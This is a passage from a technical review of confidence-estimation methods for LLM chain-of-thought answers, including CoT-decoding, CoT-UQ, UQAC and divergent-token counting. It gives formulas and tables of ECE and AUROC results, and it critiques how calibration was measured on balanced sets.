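Chain-of-thought decoding, introduced by Wang and Zhou in 2024, also scores only the answer tokens. It starts one response from each of the ten most probable first tokens and continues each greedily. The score is the average gap between the two most probable tokens at each of the $M$ positions in the answer:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\bigl(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\bigr).$$

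van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, prefer this gap to the probability itself. They argue that a token with probability 0.6 looks safe until one notices a runner-up at 0.55. Those two probabilities add up to more than 1, so the case can't occur. In general, the runner-up has at most $1 - p$, and the gap lies between $2p - 1$ and $p$. For a token with probability 0.4, the gap can be anything from 0 to 0.4, which is informative. For a token with probability 0.99, it is between 0.98 and 0.99, so the gap adds almost nothing when the reasoning has settled the answer.

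Van Niekerk and colleagues found that choosing the most confident of ten responses gave a lower ECE than greedy decoding in seven of eight comparisons. With Gemma 2 2B on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.030. The results were much worse for a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. That model answered 58.5% of GSM8K correctly with an ECE of 0.415, and 77.8% of MultiArith, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, with an ECE of 0.222. In both cases accuracy and ECE add up to 1.00, as they would if every answer had a confidence of 1.

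To find the answer in the text, *GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) appends "So the answer is:" to the finished reasoning and scores what the model writes next. It multiplies the average gap by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the reasoning length, so longer reasoning counts as more trustworthy.

This seems to contradict the finding that wrong responses are longer. The likely reason is that their prompts do not ask for reasoning, so a very short response may contain no reasoning. The full method, which also changes how the candidates are generated and combined, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 36.3% to 41.7% with Llama 3.1 8B. It lowered accuracy from 21.9% to 18.0% with Mistral 7B and from 25.4% to 21.8% with Gemma 7B.

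### CoT-UQ: the key words of each step

Instead of scoring the answer alone, one can look for the words in the reasoning on which it depends. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, have the model do this itself:

1. The model answers in numbered steps.
2. It lists the keywords in each step. A step may have none.
3. It rates the importance of each keyword to the final answer from 1 to 10.
4. A program computes a probability for each keyword from its tokens, for instance their mean or minimum, and averages these values using the ratings as weights.

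For keywords with probabilities $p_j$ and ratings $r_j$, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{\sum_j r_j\,p_j}{\sum_j r_j}.$$

Suppose three keywords have probabilities 0.95, 0.60 and 0.99 and ratings 3, 10 and 5. The weighted average is 0.77, while the plain average is 0.85. The keyword with probability 0.60 gets more weight because the answer depends on it.

The table compares the minimum token probability in the final answer with the version of CoT-UQ that uses the minimum within each keyword. 2WikiMultiHopQA resembles HotpotQA, and ASDiv is another set of arithmetic word problems.

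| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B, answer | Llama 3.1 8B, CoT-UQ | Llama 2 13B, answer | Llama 2 13B, CoT-UQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.583 | 0.644 | 0.565 | 0.672 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.568 | 0.700 | 0.513 | 0.681 |
| GSM8K | 0.550 | 0.631 | 0.538 | 0.586 |
| SVAMP | 0.548 | 0.605 | 0.551 | 0.585 |
| ASDiv | 0.587 | 0.648 | 0.577 | 0.607 |

AUROC improved in every case, so the keywords carried information that the answer tokens lacked. However, the initial scores were low, and the comparison omits the sum over the whole response and the response's length. These baselines matter most because the full product ranked answers well in the tests by Li, Qiang and colleagues. Zhang and Zhang's main results measure only ranking, although they present the method as a remedy for overconfidence.

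### UQAC: following attention back from the answer

In uncertainty quantification with attention chain (UQAC), Li, Qiang and colleagues use the model's attention to find the important tokens instead of asking the model to rate its own words.

1. Start from the answer tokens and look up how much attention the model paid to each earlier token. Reduce the weights of the ten most recent tokens, which attract attention just by being close, and ignore the marker at the start of the text.
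2. At each position, keep the 16 attention heads that focus most narrowly, and take the highest weight that any of them gives to each earlier token.
3. Add up these weights over the current tokens and select up to three earlier tokens with the highest totals, leaving out common function words.
4. Repeat from the newly selected tokens until the search finds no more tokens in the reasoning.
5. Optionally, keep only the ten selected tokens whose final-layer outputs are most similar to those of the answer tokens.
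6. Multiply the probabilities of the remaining tokens and the answer tokens.

Another version is meant to approximate the sum over different chains. It replaces one selected token at a time with an alternative that has a probability above 0.01, recalculates the product, and adds up the results. This requires seven combinations on average, which the model can process in parallel.

| Version of UQAC | GSM8K AUROC | GSM8K ECE | MATH AUROC | MATH ECE | BBH AUROC | BBH ECE |
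|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selected tokens | 0.584 | 0.374 | 0.686 | 0.428 | 0.646 | 0.234 |
| At most ten, by similarity | 0.607 | 0.280 | 0.680 | 0.216 | 0.651 | 0.221 |
| With alternatives added | 0.613 | 0.336 | 0.695 | 0.258 | 0.667 | 0.242 |

UQAC was much better calibrated than the full product but ranked answers worse on GSM8K and MATH. On MATH, keeping at most ten tokens halved the ECE of the longer chain but barely changed AUROC. One would expect this from the arithmetic alone. Ten tokens with probability 0.95 have a product of 0.60, while 2,000 have a product of practically zero, so almost any choice of ten tokens would bring the confidence back to the middle of the range.

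To test whether the attention search was needed, Li, Qiang and colleagues chose the ten tokens from the whole response by similarity alone. On three small models, AUROC fell by 0.010 on GSM8K, 0.018 on MATH and 0.014 on BBH. ECE was unchanged on GSM8K but rose by 0.026 on MATH and 0.009 on BBH. The search therefore helps a little, but most of the calibration gain remains without it.

### Windows at the beginning or end

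A fixed window is easier to compute than any of these selections. DeepConf uses the least confident window in the chain, but in Mallappa's audit its score was at chance level once the effect of length was removed.

*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* compares windows at the beginning and end of arguments that GPT-4o-mini wrote about school essays. One agent defended each essay and another criticized it. GPT-5-mini then rated how well each argument followed instructions, justified its claims and cited evidence.

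For the critical agent, the best predictor of the overall rating was the range of log-probabilities in the first three tokens, with rank correlations of 0.208 and 0.196 on the two essay sets. For the defending agent, the same range was the best predictor on one set (0.320), and the median log-probability over the whole response was best on the other (0.379). The highest log-probability among the first three tokens detected serious failures, such as invented evidence, with an AUROC of 0.849 for the defending agent on one set. The best feature for the critical agent reached only 0.638.

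These figures probably overstate how well the windows perform, because the researchers tried many combinations of window and statistic and reported the best ones on the same data. A range also measures how much the first few probabilities differ, which is not the same as low confidence. The ratings concern the quality of an argument, so the study doesn't show that the opening tokens indicate whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer.

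### Replacing the probabilities with a constant

UQAC multiplies the probabilities of selected tokens, so its confidence depends on both the probabilities and how many tokens it selects. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, separated the two. They kept the tokens that UQAC had selected, a set $S$ with $|S|$ members, and changed only the numbers being multiplied:

$$\underbrace{\prod_{t \in S} p_t}_{\text{UQAC}} \qquad \underbrace{\bar p^{\,|S|}}_{\text{mean of this response}} \qquad \underbrace{c^{\,|S|}}_{\text{shared constant}}$$

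Here $\bar p$ is the average probability of all tokens in the response, and $c$ is the average of $\bar p$ over all responses from the same model on the same dataset. With the shared constant $c$, two responses with the same number of selected tokens get the same confidence, whatever those tokens are.

In a pilot study on the Qwen2.5 models, both replacements generally lowered the ECE. UQAC's calibration gain therefore did not require the specific probabilities of the selected tokens, which made calibration worse in most cases.

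Li, Liu and colleagues appear to have used the version of UQAC without the ten-token limit. That version was the worst calibrated of the three on GSM8K and MATH. With the limit, the number of tokens would vary less, and a shared constant would give many responses the same confidence.

### Counting the tokens on which two models disagree

If a count can replace the probabilities, a better choice of what to count might improve the score. Li, Liu and colleagues count divergent tokens, the positions where two models make very different predictions. A second, smaller model reads the finished response and computes its own distribution for each next token. The researchers compare the distributions $P_t$ and $Q_t$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

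$$\text{JSD}(P_t, Q_t) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P_t + Q_t}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(P_t) - \tfrac12 H(Q_t),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no tokens. A token is divergent if the value exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set for each model family using 100 training problems. The thresholds were 0.50 for Qwen2.5, 0.60 for Qwen3 and 0.85 for Gemma 3.

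Two rules convert $m$, the number of divergent tokens, into a confidence. The simpler rule starts at 0.95 for no divergent tokens, subtracts 0.09 for each one, and stays at 0.05 from ten onwards. The other rule is $\bar p^{\,m+4}$, where $\bar p$ is the average token probability. If $\bar p$ is 0.93, this gives 0.75 with no divergent tokens, 0.52 with five and 0.36 with ten.

The main experiment covered eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They answered 500 problems from MATH (MATH-500) and three sets of problems from the AMC and AIME competitions. The models sampled 8 responses to each MATH-500 problem and 64 to each competition problem. The table shows averages over the 32 combinations of model and dataset.

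| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.393 | 0.738 |
| Mean token probability | 0.424 | 0.727 |
| UQAC | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| UQAC's tokens, mean probability substituted | 0.236 | 0.667 |
| Divergent tokens, count only | 0.130 | 0.753 |
| Divergent tokens and mean probability | 0.132 | 0.808 |
| Model trained to grade reasoning steps | 0.181 | 0.904 |

Counting divergent tokens gave the lowest ECE. Once the models had been compared, this method needed no token probabilities from the selected positions. The grader ranked answers far better than the other scores did, but it was trained on examples of good and bad reasoning.

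### Why half the answers were wrong

The ECE values are suspicious because they hardly change with accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B solved 76.1% of MATH-500 and 9.1% of AIME 2025, yet the mean token probability had an ECE of 0.453 on MATH-500 and 0.444 on AIME 2025. With an average confidence of about 0.95 on both, the expected ECEs are roughly 0.19 and 0.85.

Li, Liu and colleagues report in the paper's appendix that they balanced right and wrong responses before computing ECE and AUROC, as in the earlier UQAC experiments, with at most 500 of each. They repeated the random selection five times and averaged the results. Balancing doesn't systematically change AUROC, because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, but it changes the meaning of ECE.

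ECE is at least the difference between average confidence and average accuracy. On a balanced set the average accuracy is 0.5, so a low ECE requires an average confidence near 0.5. Reporting 0.5 for every response would give an ECE of zero, better than any score in the table.

This could explain much of the constant-substitution result. The mean token probability averaged about 0.92, and $0.92^8$ is 0.51. If UQAC selected eight tokens in every response, the shared constant would give nearly perfect calibration on the balanced set, even though the count would contain no information about errors. The test shows that the number of factors can correct the general level of confidence, but not that responses with more selected tokens are more often wrong.

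A confidence that is calibrated on a balanced set needs a correction before anyone can use it on the original questions. If $q$ is the balanced confidence and $\pi$ is the model's actual accuracy, the corrected confidence $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

A balanced confidence of 0.8 corresponds to 0.29 for Qwen2.5 7B on AIME 2025. For Gemma 3 27B on MATH-500, where accuracy was 89.2%, it corresponds to 0.97.

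On MATH-500, responses from Qwen2.5 7B were right about 98% of the time when they had no divergent tokens and about 27% of the time when they had eleven or more. Balancing changes these figures to roughly 0.94 and 0.10, so the count-only rule, with end points of 0.95 and 0.05, fits the balanced set well. On the original questions, however, a confidence of 0.05 would be far too low for responses with eleven or more divergent tokens.

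Balancing may also explain why Li, Qiang and colleagues found, in the first UQAC paper, that more accurate models had a higher ECE, with an average correlation of 0.76. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.9 for every answer. After balancing, only half of its answers are right, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.4. A more accurate model can therefore look worse calibrated just because the researchers discarded more of its right answers.

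### Better calibration with the same ranking

Another experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues shows that calibration can improve with little change in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a confidence value next to each of its answers to AIME 2024. The researchers raised this value to the power $m + 4$, where $m$ was the number of tokens on which two small Qwen2.5 models disagreed. ECE fell from 0.408 to 0.063, while AUROC rose only from 0.855 to 0.858. Across three ways of asking for a confidence and four competition sets, AUROC changed by between −0.004 and 0.020.

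So the count worked almost like a rescaling. Platt scaling might have had the same effect with a few labelled answers, but the comparison doesn't include it.

### Whether the count helps to find errors

Because the shared constant $c$ is below 1, the confidence $c^{|S|}$ falls as the number of selected tokens rises. Its AUROC is therefore the same as the count's for any such $c$. The pilot study reports only ECE for this version, so it does not show how well UQAC's count ranks answers.

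UQAC's count seems to rank answers poorly in the main results. Raising the mean token probability to the power of the count improved calibration but lowered AUROC from 0.727 to 0.667. Divergent tokens raised AUROC to 0.808, so they do carry information about errors.

How much they help depends on the questions. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the eight models.

| Question set | Length-normalized likelihood | Divergent tokens, count only | Divergent tokens and mean probability |
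|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.685 | 0.819 | 0.815 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.709 | 0.786 | 0.799 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.748 | 0.691 | 0.784 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.809 | 0.718 | 0.833 |

The count alone did better than the likelihood on the two easier sets but worse on the two harder ones. The limit of ten may explain the worse results. If most responses to a hard problem contain more than ten divergent tokens, those responses all get a confidence of 0.05 and the score can't rank them. Adding the mean probability separates them, and the combined score did better than the likelihood on all four sets.

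Length could explain part of this success, since a longer response has more places where two models can disagree. To check, Li, Liu and colleagues divided the count by the number of reasoning tokens. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy was still at least 97% in the tenth of responses with the lowest ratio and only 45% to 54% in the tenth with the highest, depending on the second model. They conclude that the count reflects more than length.

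This is reasonable evidence, but the check pools easy and hard problems. On hard problems, the two models may disagree more often and the larger one is also more likely to be wrong. The ratio could therefore predict which problems are hard without predicting which of several responses to the same problem is right. Mallappa's comparison within each problem, with the effect of length removed, would distinguish these cases.

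The experiment also doesn't test response length or the full sum of negative log-likelihoods as separate scores. In the earlier UQAC tests on MATH, the equivalent product of token probabilities gave the best ranking of any score based on token probabilities, and it benefited from length. Without the full sum for comparison, the results can't show whether counting disagreements finds more errors.
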